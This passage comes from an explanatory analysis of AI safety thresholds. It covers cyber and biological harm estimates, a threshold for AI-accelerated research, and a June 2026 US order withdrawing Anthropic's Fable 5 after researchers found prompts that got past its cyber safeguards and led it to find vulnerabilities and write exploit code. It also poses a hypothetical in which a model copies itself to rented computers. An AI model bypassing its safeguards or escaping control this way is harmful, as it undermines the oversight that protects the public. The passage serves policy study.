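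A bigger problem is that the harm estimate has little to do with the proposed threshold. A model reaches that threshold when it first completes AISI's simulated 32-step attack. But about 73% of the estimated harm comes from high-volume crimes that require much less skill, and the researchers calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm. If they are right, a threshold based on harm should come much earlier; otherwise, the case for restricting Mythos Preview has to rest on the rarer, more sophisticated attacks.

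The researchers reply that their threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had completed the simulation before 2026, so they regard the first success as a real change in ability, and a line between zero and one is harder to dispute than one between, say, 4% and 5%. This makes the first success a good focal point in Schelling's sense. Companies could agree on it fairly easily, and outsiders could check it by running the same test. But it shows only that a model can do something new, and that may not be the point at which the model becomes too dangerous to release.

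### Why biology has no common number

The same method does not yet produce a biological threshold. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can compare their estimates with reports of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check estimates of how many people would attempt one, how often they would succeed or how many people would die. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore relies on experts' judgments about hypothetical attackers.

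The available tests also cover the wrong parts of the problem. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Common tests mostly measure knowledge for planning and some of the laboratory work. Few good tests cover turning an agent into a weapon, and the paper identifies none specifically for releasing it. If nearly everyone fails at those later stages, even a large improvement in planning will have little effect.

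But some stages can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can obtain a pathogen by either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9²). An estimate that considers only one route would understate that chance by about half.

The researchers describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates over many runs to reflect the uncertainty. The developer would have to respond if at least 10% of the runs showed the model doubling an attacker's overall chance of success, provided the help came at the stages that currently stop people. This would suit the grey zone well, because the developer would act on a substantial possibility of danger without waiting for proof. Nobody has yet collected the estimates this threshold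 would need.

The companies already use similar language about helping novices, but they are unlikely to apply it consistently, since even one company can struggle to apply its own wording. According to the paper, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the company's novice threshold. It also conceded that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, would already cover many models, and said it would probably revise the wording.

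### A threshold for automated AI research

For AI that speeds up AI research, the researchers compare how much acceleration each company's threshold requires. They do not try to estimate harm.

| Company | Required speed of AI progress | Progress beyond the usual trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the usual rate, for a year | (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months' worth |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 rate, for "several months" | (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months' worth, if "several" means three |
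| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" compared with the past | Not specified |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes OpenAI's version of the threshold as the common minimum. A model meets it by causing progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The paper measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compares a company's latest model with one released at least three months earlier, and both with a trend from a fixed period, so that the latest models don't raise the trend.

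The paper applies the rule to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. To reach five times the trend, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

The rule is easy to check but probably too lenient. A company that progressed at four times the usual rate for a year would make four years' progress without triggering it. If Anthropic kept up the 2.7-fold rate for a year, plausibly in large part because of automation, it would meet its own threshold but not the common one.

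The table suggests a simple improvement. Companies could agree to respond when they gain 12 months' worth of progress beyond the trend within any 12-month period. A company progressing at five times the usual rate would reach that threshold in three months, and one progressing at 2.7 times the usual rate would reach it in about seven.

Any such rule would still detect the acceleration only after it had happened. A company could also make its progress look slower by delaying a release, so outsiders would need to know when it finished training the model. They would also have to establish whether automation caused the acceleration. The researchers suggest that faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. That would avoid the argument over causes, but companies would have to respond even when automation was not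 the cause.

### The American intervention of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although there was no agreed threshold for doing so. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 for general use, with strong cyber safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
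| June 12 | The government orders Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends it for everyone |
| June 26 | The government allows some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government feared hostile actors could use jailbreaks to bypass the safeguards.

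Anthropic disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop new frontier model releases. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

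If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have, but the government still had some reason for concern. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so even a minor bypass raised the question of whether someone could find a worse one. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

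The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how well the safeguards had to work. A capability threshold alone would not have settled this, because Anthropic already treated the model as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, even though it had no cyber threshold. The companies and the government would also have needed to agree on what kind of jailbreak shows that the safeguards are inadequate, who checks the evidence, and what the developer has to fix before it can restore access.

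The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It applied to foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, but would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the organizations using Mythos 5 for defense. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

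To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, according to Bove, that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, but other developers could not test their own models against that standard.

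Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about serious jailbreaks, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Early access could help the government raise objections before millions of people start using a model. But these were promises by one company that wanted its product back. Bove notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could disrupt the sale. A company with less at stake, or better relations with the administration, might have accepted very different terms.

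Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first two measures.

A shared scale would have made the June dispute easier to discuss, but the initial proposal did not include a score at which a government should withdraw a model or allow it back. Its baseline also changes over time, because it compares each jailbreak with the tools widely available at the time, including weaker AI models. SB 53 leaves those models out of its comparison.

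Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Such a process would address its complaint about June, though someone would still have to decide what counts as unsafe.

### Preparing governments to respond

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments instead start by imagining a wide range of AI crises, then work out what they would need to be able to do in each. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers. Officials can already ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether it could legally make the cloud company shut the computers down. They do not need to agree on how likely this is.

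Preparing too narrowly has hurt governments before. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without having symptoms. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues choose a varied set of scenarios, which cover four kinds of crisis (biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power) and differ in features such as whether someone caused the crisis deliberately.

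In a small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 government abilities they had listed. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries were rated useful under most of the strategies a government might choose, but they rarely resolved a crisis by themselves. Mobilizing institutions could do so without excessive side effects in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two for each ability, so they present the results mainly as a demonstration of the method.

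This kind of planning makes thresholds more useful but cannot replace them, because a government that knows exactly how to contain a deployed model still needs to decide when to do it. Mengesha and colleagues accept this, and also want governments to be able to harmonize, verify and enforce developers' if-then commitments.

Governments also need a safety margin. In the pilot, responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government abilities rated, and most of the 13 would not be available in time without preparation. If an agency lacks a legal power it needs, passing a new law could take two years. If a dangerous AI ability doubles every eight months, it would grow eightfold in that time, so legislators would have to start when models were only an eighth of the way to the threshold.
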